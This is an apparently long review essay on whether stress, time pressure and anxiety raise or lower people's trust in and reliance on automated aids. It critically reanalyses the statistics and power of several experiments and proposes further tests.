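The workload finding has a measurement problem. Pearson and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.49. Alpha shows how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, and researchers usually look for a value of at least 0.7. The trust questionnaires scored between 0.87 and 0.90. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the workload question about physical effort made little sense to people using a mouse and keyboard.

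Inconsistent answers usually make a real relationship look weaker, so the true link between workload and distrust could be stronger than −0.25. But a low alpha also makes it harder to know what the score represents. Students with a high total might have found the task mentally demanding, felt frustrated, or thought they had done badly. A student who could not understand the map would probably report both frustration and low trust in it, even if workload had not caused the distrust.

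The paper's table of averages also seems to be mislabelled. The reported standardised coefficient of −0.25 should equal the raw coefficient, −1.26, multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome. The standard deviations printed for workload and trust in the map give −1.26 × 9.38 ÷ 9.30, or about −1.27, while those printed for perceived risk and trust in the officer give −1.26 × 1.07 ÷ 5.48, or about −0.25. The reported result is therefore probably sound, but the averages in the table are best not used.

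Pearson and colleagues explain the link with workload through what they call cognitive overhead, the extra work of dealing with an automated aid. Someone who is already busy may not trust the aid because they have too little attention left to judge whether it deserves trust. The argument about vigilance is different, because a vigilant person trusts an aid less after examining it more closely. The case for greater reliance starts from the same lack of attention as the overhead argument, and the two could both be right because a person can follow an aid without trusting it.

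The automation in this study was also only a map. Someone who distrusted it may actually have doubted their own ability to read it, or doubted that past attacks predict future ones. Relying on an autopilot that acts by itself, or on a program that gives a diagnosis without showing its evidence, takes a different kind of trust.

Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on the map at higher risk, which seems to contradict the idea that people in danger turn to a human. But they measured reliance, not trust. Each of the 126 students in Pearson and colleagues' study also picked a route, so the researchers could have compared the two by checking whether students who trusted the officer more actually followed him.

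The studies also made different comparisons. Lyons and Stokes compared the same people at different levels of danger, while Pearson and colleagues compared different people who faced the same scenario. For example, an anxious student might feel more at risk than a calm one and trust the officer more in every situation, while both students rely more on the map as attacks become more likely. A study that follows each student through several levels of danger would find that risk increases reliance on the map. A study that compares the two students at one level would find that the one who feels more at risk trusts the officer more. Both findings would be correct, but only the first would show what happens when danger increases.

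Another conference paper from the same university, whose contributors include Streck, Simons-Rudolph and Mayhorn, probably reports the same experiment as the paper by Pearson and colleagues, because the two abstracts begin in almost the same words. It should not count as a second study with the same result.

### How much support other research adds

Papers that argue for lower trust under threat often cite earlier work without describing it. Shaw based the prediction for the air defence game partly on Perkins and colleagues (2010), but does not describe their method or results and leaves the paper out of the reference list. Yang and colleagues cite Litaker and Mayhorn (2020) for the claim that stress reduces trust and reliance, but do not give the sample size or describe what participants faced. These citations show that some researchers treat the effect as established, but readers cannot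 judge from them how large it was or what produced it.

Yang and colleagues cite the experiment by Satterfield and her colleagues for the same claim about stress, but this goes further than the evidence. The experiment varied how much money people could lose, and Shaw, in describing it, mentions no measure of whether anyone felt stressed. People can guard $40 more carefully than $10 without feeling stressed.

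Shaw's other reason for expecting lower trust comes from the ultimatum game, an economics experiment in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Shaw cites studies in which second players became more willing to accept a low offer when more money was at stake. It is hard to see why this should predict less trust in a machine, because the second player knows the offer before deciding and doesn't need any trust to accept it. If the result applies to automation at all, it suggests that high stakes make people more willing to settle for what a partner offers.

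In a review, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker distinguish situational risk, which comes from the circumstances, from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular partner. Someone in a car in a snowstorm faces situational risk whether she or the car is steering. If she thinks the car's automated steering may fail on ice, she also sees a relational risk in relying on it. According to the review, the few studies available show that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust, and that situational risk affects whether people behave as if they trust the automation.

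The strong result is nearly true by definition, since a person who thinks an aid is likely to harm them already distrusts it. The distinction still makes the case for lower trust more precise. Danger should reduce trust when it gives people a reason to doubt the aid itself, as ice does for the driver. If the danger has nothing to do with the aid's weaknesses, people may want to check the aid more often without trusting it less.

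A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that fear alone lowers trust. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in people who used a decision aid for X-ray screening. The emotions had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it, but people's general propensity to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid. Shirase reports success in inducing only "certain emotional states", so the result is a weaker test of fear if fear was not among them. In an experiment with 36 participants, Yang and colleagues found that highly stressed people gave lower trust ratings but did not follow the AI advisor's recommendations significantly less often.

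## The case that stress alone sets no direction

A stressed person may follow an automated aid because checking it takes effort, or may ignore it because they don't want to depend on something they can't control. If both reactions are common, we can't predict from stress alone whether someone will rely on the aid more or less. That would depend on other things, such as the task, how the aid presents its advice and who is using it.

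Stress could still affect reliance without consistently raising or lowering it. When a study finds no average change in reliance, stress may have had no effect, it may have raised reliance in some people and lowered it in others so that the effects cancelled out, or the study may have been too small to detect a real change.

Ranes and colleagues describe earlier research on task difficulty as contradictory. Some studies suggest that people use automation more in demanding tasks to ease the mental burden, while others suggest that they stop using it because they feel more vulnerable or less in control. Ranes and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends partly on the individual and on whether people activate the automation on their own initiative or in response to a prompt.

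Whether people see the advice before or after making their own decision may matter too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, compares two earlier experiments on time pressure. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation first, and time pressure may have made them less likely to depart from it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people decided first, and they were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Hurried people may have stuck with whichever answer came first, which would raise reliance on the AI in the first experiment and lower it in the second.

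Order can't be the whole explanation, though. The participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* had their own estimates to compare with the aid's, and time pressure still moved them towards the aid.

### More trust but no more reliance

The best evidence for this view comes from two experiments that measured both trust and reliance. McGuire and Bernkopf ran theirs at the Naval Postgraduate School in California with 80 people, of whom 75 were on active military duty and 63 were men. They had planned a larger sample, but COVID closures cut the study short.

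Participants looked for a pattern in a sequence of numbers and predicted whether the next would be 1, 2 or 3. They made a choice, saw an AI partner's choice, and then gave a final answer. One partner, ALEX, was right 90% of the time and the other, SAML, 60%. The researchers said that both were about 90% reliable, so participants could learn only from experience that SAML was much less reliable than they had been told.

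After 40 practice trials, half the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test and half through the placebo version. Everyone then completed 100 trials and earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but the researchers told only half of them, the "motivated" group, about the money.

In McGuire and Bernkopf's study, stressed participants gave higher trust ratings across the two partners (p = 0.009). The reported statistics imply a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Stress had no significant overall effect on how often participants switched to a partner's answer. The researchers had predicted that stress would increase reliance and leave trust unchanged.

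The reliance measure did detect a difference between the partners, because participants followed ALEX much more often than SAML. But the increase in trust may be limited to the questionnaire. Participants also played a trust game, in which money they invested with a partner would be multiplied and the partner could return some of it. They invested more with ALEX than with SAML, but the paper reports no effect of stress on investment.

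### The result for men

McGuire and Bernkopf also report that, among men who didn't know about the payment, the high-stress group relied on ALEX less than the low-stress group (p = 0.034). The group averages were about four-fifths of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.81). If the result is real, stress made these men underuse an aid that was right nine times out of ten.

But the comparison involves only 31 men. With two groups of 15 or 16, a difference needs a d of about 0.73 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, the result can be significant only when chance exaggerates the effect. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from 0.1 to 1.5, which includes both trivial and very large effects.

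The researchers also had several chances to find such a result. With two partners and two payment conditions, there are four ways to compare stressed and unstressed men. If stress had no effect and the four comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one falling below p = 0.05 would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

A common correction for four comparisons requires p to be below 0.0125, and 0.034 is well above that. McGuire and Bernkopf also looked at the men separately only where the men's results differed from the combined ones, which makes a chance finding more likely to appear in the paper.

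The experiment can't show that men react differently from women either, because it had only 17 women. A 2019 conference paper, *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, set out the plan for the experiment, and its abstract mentions stress, reliability and motivation but not sex. The 2023 paper includes sex differences among its aims but contains no prediction about them.

There is stronger evidence that motivation affected the stressed men. Those who knew about the payment relied on ALEX far more than those who didn't (p < 0.001, d = 1.47). They also distinguished better between the partners, following ALEX 27 percentage points more often than SAML, compared with 10 points among those who didn't know. This supports the view that the effect of stress depends on other conditions, though the evidence comes from only 29 men.

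### Less trust but no less reliance

Yang and colleagues used a milder procedure and got the opposite result for trust. They divided 36 people aged 18 to 32 into three groups of 12. Each participant read a short text about a COVID-19 emergency and spent three minutes imagining being in it. The texts described more severe events for the groups meant to feel more stress. Negative emotion scores rose by about 10 points in the high-stress group and 4.5 in the medium-stress group, and did not change significantly in the low-stress group.

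Participants then tried to keep that state of mind while making decisions about life in quarantine. They arranged a schedule, chose supplies for themselves and chose supplies for a group. Each task had five questions, each with four options and no correct answer. After each choice, a virtual adviser called NAO recommended an option, and the participant could accept or reject it.

On a seven-point scale, trust in NAO averaged 3.69 in the high-stress group and 4.66 in the low-stress group (p = 0.030, d = 1.15). Yang and colleagues had predicted that stress would lower trust. They had also predicted that stressed people would accept fewer recommendations, but acceptance didn't differ significantly between the groups.

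When participants chose supplies for a group, the averages were reversed. The high-stress group switched to NAO's recommendation in 55% of disagreements, compared with 30% in the low-stress group. Six of the 12 highly stressed participants said in interviews that they were more inclined to consider NAO's advice for these decisions. Their inclination may have more to do with responsibility for others than with trust.

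That difference of 25 percentage points is very uncertain. The reported averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval from −4 to 54 points, so stress could have slightly reduced acceptance or greatly raised it. It is also the pattern that stood out among three tasks, and Yang and colleagues describe it only as a trend.

Yang and colleagues also measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex by shining light through the scalp at 19 points, or channels. They counted the channels that showed a significant increase in each group:

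| Stage | High stress | Low stress |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the emergency | 10 | 5 |
| Deciding alone | 9 | 3 |
| Deciding with NAO | 4 | 7 |

They suggest that the drop in activity among highly stressed people when NAO advised them may be evidence of lower trust. But it could equally mean that these people left more of the thinking to NAO, which would be a form of reliance. Counts of significant channels are also a poor way to compare the groups, because a channel can just reach significance in one group and just miss it in the other even when the groups hardly differ.

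### Why the two studies disagree about trust

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations for the increase in McGuire and Bernkopf's study and 0.3 to 2.0 for the decrease in Yang and colleagues' study. Unless one of the findings is a fluke or badly exaggerated, some difference between the experiments must have reversed the effect.

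The timing of the stress is one possible explanation for the different results. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants had finished the speech and arithmetic before they worked with the aids, while Yang and colleagues asked people to stay in the imagined emergency throughout the task. Someone trying to feel anxious may answer almost any question gloomily, including one about a computer adviser, without thinking less of the adviser in particular.

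The participants also knew different amounts about the aids. The naval participants could learn how often ALEX and SAML were right over 140 trials, including practice. Yang and colleagues' participants had no way to learn how good NAO was, because their questions had no correct answers. Mood may affect trust more when people have little else to base their trust on.

The naval participants were also older, with an average age of 32 compared with 23 in the other study, and most were serving in the military. With only two experiments that differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference was responsible. A follow-up could test the timing by giving everyone the same aid and measuring trust both during a stressor and after it ends.

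### The gap between trust ratings and behaviour

In both experiments, stress changed what people said about the aids without a detectable change in how often they followed them. Reported trust rose under stress in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment and fell in Yang and colleagues', so the questionnaires alone would support opposite conclusions about trust and reveal little about reliance.

McGuire and Bernkopf tested whether people who invested more with a partner also followed it more often. For ALEX, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in investment accounted for about 4% of the variation in reliance. For SAML, the correlation was close to zero.

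They add that the link for ALEX was significant in the high-stress group (r = 0.29) but not in the low-stress group (r = 0.12). With groups of about 40, a difference of this size between the two correlations could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.4), so it isn't good evidence that stressed people act more on their trust.

Even the correlations reported as significant are doubtful. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for both the 0.20 and 0.29 correlations, which matches a one-sided test, one that looks for a link in a single direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08 and 0.07, so neither correlation would be significant. The paper's correlations between investment and perceived reliability match two-sided tests, so it may not have used the same type of test for every result.

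The gap could still be smaller than it looks, because reliance is harder to measure than trust. Suppose someone would follow an aid in 60% of their disagreements with it over the long run. If we observe only four disagreements, the observed rate will typically differ from 60% by about 24 percentage points by chance. With 28 disagreements, it will typically differ by about 9 points.

Yang and colleagues measured reliance from at most five disagreements per person in each task, while their trust score averaged the answers to 12 questions. Stress might therefore have affected trust and reliance equally, and the trust questionnaire might have been the only measure precise enough to detect the effect.

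### Emotions and lasting differences between people

Shirase found no significant relationship between any of the emotions studied, including fear, and trust or reliance, though people's propensity to trust did predict their initial trust. If stress raised or lowered trust by producing a particular emotion, then producing that emotion should have had the same effect.

This supports the view that feelings alone don't determine the outcome, but it is only indirect evidence about stress. A person can be afraid without the racing heart and loss of control that the Trier test produces. The dissertation's abstract gives no sample size, so we can't judge how large an effect the study might have missed.

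Shirase's supervisor, Stephanie Merritt, had earlier reported in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011) that happiness increased people's trust in an automated system and their liking for it. Early in the task, only liking predicted reliance, while trust predicted it later. People's estimates of the machine's accuracy and of their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any stage. A stressor might therefore affect reliance by making people dislike the aid, even if they still think it is as accurate as before. A study that measures trust only at the end could miss this.

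Among the 17 Army aviators whom Ranes and colleagues tested, a lasting, general inclination to trust automation also predicted higher trust ratings after each trial (p = 0.047).

Although this trait predicted ratings, it did not significantly predict how much the aviators used the automation. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Professional experience may predict behaviour better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people with more clinical experience moved less towards the AI's estimates (p < 0.001).

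These differences make the effect of stress harder to detect. When researchers compare a stressed group with a calm one, the averages also reflect who happened to be in each group. A few especially trusting people in the calm group could hide an increase in trust in the stressed group.

### How large an effect the studies could miss

We can calculate how likely each experiment was to detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, and call this chance the study's power. For two groups of *n* people and the usual threshold of p = 0.05, the smallest effect that meets this target is approximately:

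d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With 40 people per group, the formula gives 2.8 × √0.05, or 0.63. With 12 per group, it gives 1.14, while an exact calculation that allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples gives about 1.2. The table also shows each comparison's chance of detecting a d of 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect with 80% power | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 |
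|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, high and low stress | 12 | 1.2 | 22% |
| McGuire and Bernkopf, men not told of payment | 15 or 16 | 1.0 | 27% |
| McGuire and Bernkopf, all participants | 39 and 41 | 0.63 | 60% |

These figures are approximate, partly because Yang and colleagues compared three groups at once with a test that ranks people's scores, but small corrections wouldn't change the conclusion. If reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, McGuire and Bernkopf would have had a good chance of detecting a change of 9 or 10 points, but not one of 4 or 5.

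Two null results are only slightly more informative than one. If stress had a medium effect on reliance, McGuire and Bernkopf would have missed it 40% of the time and Yang and colleagues 78% of the time. The chance that both would miss it is 0.40 × 0.78, or 31%. If the true effect were 0.3, that chance would be about two in three.

Researchers can conclude that stress has no important effect only if the whole confidence interval lies within the range of effects too small to matter. Even if McGuire and Bernkopf had found the same average reliance in both groups, their 95% interval would have run from about −0.44 to 0.44 standard deviations. For two groups of 12, it would run from about −0.85 to 0.85. Neither study can therefore rule out a useful increase or a harmful decrease.

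Small samples also make significant results less trustworthy. After Yang and colleagues corrected for comparing three groups, two groups of 12 had to differ by a d of about 1 to be significant. Their trust result, a d of 1.15, is just above this. If the true decrease were half a standard deviation, any significant estimate of it would be at least twice too large.

### Evidence that pressure does have a direction

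Some researchers consider the direction settled, at least for time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI tools, says there is "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools and cites seven studies. It then uses this effect to check the measure. Programmers have either one hour or four hours to complete a coding task, with 20 participants in each condition, and the measure should give higher scores to those with one hour.

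This experiment can't provide independent evidence about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less. If the scores are higher with less time, that supports the measure only if people under time pressure do rely more, which the experiment assumes. If the scores are no higher, the researchers can't tell whether the measure or the assumption is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* is a more serious challenge. It found that time pressure increased reliance by about 0.46 standard deviations. An experiment like McGuire and Bernkopf's would detect an effect of that size only about half the time, and one like Yang and colleagues' about one time in five.

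The pathology study could detect the effect with only 28 people because it compared each person with themselves, which keeps many of the lasting differences between people out of the comparison. Judging by the reported statistics, this design would need about 36 people for 80% power, compared with about 150 if each person took part in only one condition.

The pathology result therefore shows that at least one kind of pressure can shift trust in a particular direction, and that the two stress experiments could easily have missed a similar effect. It doesn't refute the claim about stress, since the pressure came from a deadline. Monroe and Vangsness also used time pressure and found that task difficulty and stress significantly affected trust in a navigation aid. That is evidence that pressure affects trust, but their abstract doesn't give the direction of the effect.

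Research on stakes is no more consistent. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), higher stakes had no significant effect on two measures of appropriate reliance, though people tended to give in to wrong advice more often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. The two results may not conflict, because asking for advice is a different decision from accepting it.

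A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could overcome the problem of small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) drew 164 effect sizes from 30 studies. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* did something similar for AI, grouping influences by whether they came from the person, the AI or their shared context. Both are about trust, and nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of how stress affects reliance. Pooling would help only if the analysts separated stress from time pressure and ratings from behaviour. A simple average of the trust results from McGuire and Bernkopf and from Yang and colleagues would fall between an increase and a decrease, so it would not describe either experiment.

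### What an unchanged average can hide

Pressure can also make people use an aid less well without changing how often they follow it. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. When they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, they were less accurate in choosing which advice to accept and reported a higher workload.

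Suppose an aid disagrees with a person 100 times, and the aid is right in 80 cases and the person in 20. When calm, the person accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. When stressed, they accept 64 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. Reliance is 76% both times, but mistakes rise from 12 to 28. A study that reported only overall reliance would find no effect of stress, even though the person had become much worse at telling good advice from bad.

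Opposite reactions in different people can also cancel out. McGuire and Bernkopf cite research on risky decisions in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer. If stress has similarly opposite effects on trust in automated aids, an experiment with equal numbers of men and women could find no change in average trust even if nearly every participant's trust changed.

To detect this, researchers would have to test the same people several times when stressed and several times when calm. That would show whether some people consistently rely more on automation under stress and others less, or whether their scores just vary from one session to the next. McGuire and Bernkopf put each person in only one stress condition, as did Yang and colleagues, so their data can't show whether people react in opposite ways or don't react at all.

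## Whether pressure lowers confidence in oneself or in the aid

The same stressor may make people rely on an automated aid more or less, because it can lower their confidence in themselves, in the aid, or in both. Their choice depends on which confidence has fallen further. A nurse with less time for each dose may doubt her own arithmetic and rely on a program that calculates the dose. If something then makes her doubt the program even more, she may go back to her own arithmetic.

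John Lee and Neville Moray developed this idea by studying people who could run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. In 1994 they reported that operators generally used the controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves, and took manual control when the reverse was true. Gao and Lee's formula, P = T − SC, expresses the same comparison.

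Trust alone predicted much less. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three correlations from an earlier experiment by Lee and Moray with 18 people, all weak and negative (between −0.17 and −0.23). By contrast, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a model combining trust, self-confidence and "individual biases" accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how operators divided the work. Those biases are each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control, so the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains only part of that figure.

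### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a person expects to get 80% of cases right and the aid to get 75% right, so they work alone. A time limit then lowers their estimate of their own accuracy to 65%, and they start relying on the aid. If an alarm also lowers their estimate of the aid's accuracy to 60%, they go back to working alone.

| Situation | Expects of self | Expects of aid | Aid minus self | Choice |
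|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 75% | −5 | Works alone |
| Time limit | 65% | 75% | +10 | Relies on the aid |
| Time limit and alarm | 65% | 60% | −5 | Works alone |

The change in preference follows from the formula:

change in P = fall in self-confidence − fall in trust

The time limit changes P by 15 − 0 = 15 points, enough to overcome the starting gap of 5. Adding the alarm makes the total change 15 − 15 = 0. A researcher who recorded only the person's choices when calm and when alarmed would find no effect, even though both estimates had fallen by 15 points. This could be why Yang and colleagues found lower trust without a clear change in reliance.

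The effect of pressure depends as much on the initial gap between people's confidence in themselves and in the aid as on the stressor. Someone whose expected accuracy fell from 95% to 80% under a time limit would still work alone if they expected the aid to get less than 80% right. Pressure should therefore change the choices of people who were close to undecided, so whether an experiment finds an effect may depend on how many such people it includes.

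In this example, trust is an estimate of accuracy, and the estimates may be wrong. If the aid still gets 75% of cases right after the alarm and the person actually gets 65%, working alone means ten fewer correct answers in every hundred than following the aid.

### What anxiety does to self-confidence

The most direct evidence that an emotional stressor lowers self-confidence comes from experiments with human advisers. In eight experiments, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012, *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*) made some people anxious and measured how they responded to advice.

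In the first, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Some then watched a film clip of a mountaineering accident, and the others watched a documentary about fish. After rating their confidence in their own judgement, they could choose to see another participant's guesses before guessing again. Self-confidence averaged 4.87 in the anxious group and 6.21 in the neutral group. Advice was requested by 90% of the anxious group and 72% of the neutral group. Among those who asked, the average weight of advice was 0.55 for anxious students and 0.39 for the others. The accident clip was unrelated to guessing weights, so the anxious students had no good reason to doubt themselves.

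Anger had the opposite effect. In a second experiment with 127 students, those who watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly became more confident in their estimates and used advice less than the neutral group. Both emotions are unpleasant, but Gino and colleagues argue that anxiety makes people feel uncertain and anger makes them feel certain. Stressful work can provoke either emotion, so the same deadline might lead an anxious operator to rely on an aid and an angry one to ignore it.

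Another of the experiments bears on the argument that people under pressure accept advice because thinking has become harder. After writing about either an anxious experience or an ordinary evening, 122 people typed the colour of words that named a different colour. This task slowed the anxious group more. Low self-confidence predicted how far people moved towards advice about the value of coins in a jar, but how much they slowed down did not. This suggests that they relied on advice because they had lost confidence rather than because they were thinking less well, though a single typing task is a rough measure of how well someone can think. The researchers also didn't manipulate self-confidence separately, so something else that anxiety changes could have produced the link between low confidence and taking advice.

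Anxious people were also worse at telling good advisers from poor ones. Gino and colleagues told 118 students that their adviser had been accurate either 80% or 50% of the time, but gave everyone the same advice. The students rated its quality out of seven.

| | 80% accurate adviser | 50% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, neutral students | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Weight of advice, anxious students | 0.56 | 0.60 |
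| Rated quality, neutral students | 5.44 | 3.80 |
| Rated quality, anxious students | 5.54 | 5.42 |

Anxiety hardly changed how students rated the better adviser's advice, but it raised the weight they gave that advice from 0.34 to 0.56. A fall in self-confidence would explain this. With the poorer adviser, anxious students also rated the advice much more highly than neutral students did, so both terms in the formula moved towards greater reliance. In a further experiment, neutral students gave a weight of 0.15 to an adviser who they knew would earn more if they guessed too high, and 0.34 to one without this incentive, while anxious students gave the two advisers similar weights (0.61 and 0.58).

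Gino and colleagues explain that people who are unsure of their own estimate will accept a wider range of other estimates as reasonable. If so, self-confidence and trust aren't independent. Losing self-confidence could make a poor adviser look better, and subtracting one rating from the other would count a single change twice.

### Whether this carries over to automated aids

The fall in self-confidence probably carries over to automated aids, because it concerns people's view of their own ability, and in several experiments the researchers measured it before any advice appeared. The advice also resembled an aid's output, since it was usually a number on a screen from someone the participant never met.

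The higher opinion of the adviser is less likely to carry over to an automated aid. Gino and colleagues suggest that anxious people may take advice partly because they want contact with others, and a program may not satisfy that need. People who think machines are likely to break down might also become more suspicious of them when anxious. Shirase's X-ray experiment found no clear link between emotion and trust in an aid.

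There is also reason for caution about the original results. Brooks's (2013) dissertation, *Worry at Work*, reprints the paper as a chapter. For one experiment there, Brooks reports lower self-confidence in the anxious group, but the printed averages are 3.62 for that group and 3.00 for the neutral one. The two numbers may have been swapped.

The other, more serious concern is whether the data are sound. In June 2023, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The paper on anxiety was not one of the four. Six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, created Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in her papers, which has a page for this one. The organisers post co-authors' answers without vetting them, so a listing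 there doesn't settle the question. Eight experiments with similar results would normally be strong evidence, but here a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

### When harder work changes the comparison

Patton's experiments with automation measured both trust and self-confidence. They varied task difficulty but were not designed to cause stress.

In one online study, 86 people tried to find a hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships by watching how the ships moved. They first did the task both by hand and with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships, and then chose on each trial whether to turn the aid on. After those trials, they rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in doing the task without it.

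People who went from 2 ships to 15 lost confidence in themselves but not in the aid. Their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, while their trust in the aid was 3.20 before and 3.21 after. Trust minus self-confidence rose from −0.11 to 0.78. Across all participants, use of the aid was 45% with 2 ships and 78% with 15. These real ratings follow the same pattern as the time-limit step of the illustration, although the pressure came from a crowded screen instead of a time limit.

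In an experiment by Patton, about 150 students dispatched trucks when they were full, with or without an alert that was right on 13 of 15 trucks, while also matching package codes. When Patton made the codes harder to tell apart, success at dispatching fell from 63% to 57% and students rated their workload higher. But their self-confidence (6.55 and 6.33 out of 10, p = 0.11) and their use of the alert hardly changed. The students performed worse without concluding that they needed more help, although some may have seen no connection between the harder codes and the alert, which helped only with the trucks.

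Together, these results suggest that pressure changes how much people use the aid mainly when they notice that pressure has made them worse at the job. People are often poor judges of this. In an earlier version of the ship task with 50 people, accuracy without the aid had essentially no correlation with choosing to use it (r = 0.007).

In the experiment with 2, 15 and 28 ships, trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. The correlation for self-confidence alone was nearly as strong, at −0.28. The number of ships still predicted use after Patton controlled for self-confidence, so harder work also increased use in some other way.

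The contrast with Lee's figure of more than 60% is smaller than it looks, because Lee's model followed operators over time and included their individual biases, while Patton's correlation used only the two ratings. Subtracting one noisy rating from another may also have weakened the correlation. If each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has an error with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Patton tried to avoid this problem by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but the combined answers predicted use slightly less well (r = 0.24).

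### The missing measurements

No experiment appears to have measured both trust in an aid and self-confidence before and after stressing people. Gino and colleagues measured self-confidence only after inducing the emotion. They assigned people to groups at random, so they could compare the groups' averages, but they couldn't tell how much each person's self-confidence had changed. Patton's experiments didn't include a stressor.

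This gap makes the account too easy to defend. Unless a study measures both self-confidence and trust, a supporter can explain any increase in reliance under stress by saying that self-confidence fell further than trust, and any decrease by saying that trust fell further.

A proper test would ask people, before and after a stressor, how many of the next 100 cases they expect to get right alone and how many they expect the aid to get right. The account predicts that people will rely on the aid more if their estimate for themselves falls further than their estimate for the aid, and less if the reverse happens. The account would fail if everyone's reliance shifted in the same direction regardless of their estimates.

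Asking the questions could influence the result, though. Patton asked students about trust only after they had chosen whether to use the automation, so that the questions wouldn't make them think more about trust. But people may report more trust in something they have just decided to use. Researchers could avoid both problems by questioning only some participants, and doing so before the choice, then checking whether they chose differently from the rest.

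### People who may not compare at all

Comparing oneself with an aid takes attention, which is scarce under pressure. A stressed person might instead keep doing whatever they were already doing. This may be what happened with the hurried participants who seemed to stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's.

Research on adjustable automation gives this objection some support. Patton cites a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people tended to choose one level of automation and stay with it. In a study by Harris and colleagues, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners, partly because switching took them less mental effort. If stress makes switching harder again, it could keep people on their current setting whatever they think of the aid.

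The comparison between trust and self-confidence can't explain one result of the truck experiment. Students who had first done the task by hand later turned the automation on more often than those who had started with it (p = 0.04), but the average gap between trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the automation more obvious.

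Habit can't fully explain people's use of the aid either. In Patton's 50-person ship experiment, the aid was off at the start of every trial, yet people turned it on more than half the time. In the later experiment, people used it much more with 15 ships than with 2. These people were responding to the task, but none of them faced a threat, so the results don't answer the objection, which concerns people under threat.

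To test whether stress makes people stick with the default, researchers could start half the participants with the aid on and half with it off, and have everyone work both calm and stressed. If stress has this effect, it should increase use of the aid in the first group and reduce it in the second. If people are still comparing the aid with themselves, and stress mainly lowers their self-confidence, use should rise in both groups.

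## How the aid's reliability and visible errors change the response

An alarm can lower people's trust in an aid, and so can the aid's own mistakes. Suppose someone has seen an aid get nine cases right and one wrong, and estimates that it is 90% reliable. They get 75% of cases right on their own, so they use the aid. Then they notice another mistake. If they count it like any other case, their estimate falls to 9 out of 11, or 82%, and they keep using the aid. If the mistake shocks them so much that they count it five times, their estimate falls to 9 out of 15, or 60%, and they go back to working alone.

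If the new mistake counts *w* times, the estimate becomes:

9 ÷ (10 + w)

This falls below 75% when *w* is more than 2, so a fairly mild overreaction is enough to make the person drop a good aid. After a longer record of 90 successes and 10 failures, the new mistake would have to count as more than 20 failures to have the same effect.

Once a person's estimate of the aid's reliability has fallen to 60%, it takes nine correct answers in a row to bring it back to 75%. Someone who no longer looks at the aid's answers won't see the correct ones, so a single overreaction can lead to lasting disuse.

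### Why one mistake can count for so much

One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema (Spain, 2009, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*). Because a mistake violates this expectation, people remember the mistake easily, underestimate the aid's reliability and use the aid too little.

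*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, and a program told them whether it had detected one. Students with little experience of the program considered it trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

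The researchers told some students that the program looked for human shapes and that a shadow can sometimes have one. Students who knew why the program might err trusted it more and relied on it more. But the explanation also raised trust even when trust wasn't warranted, so it remedied disuse but could also cause overreliance.

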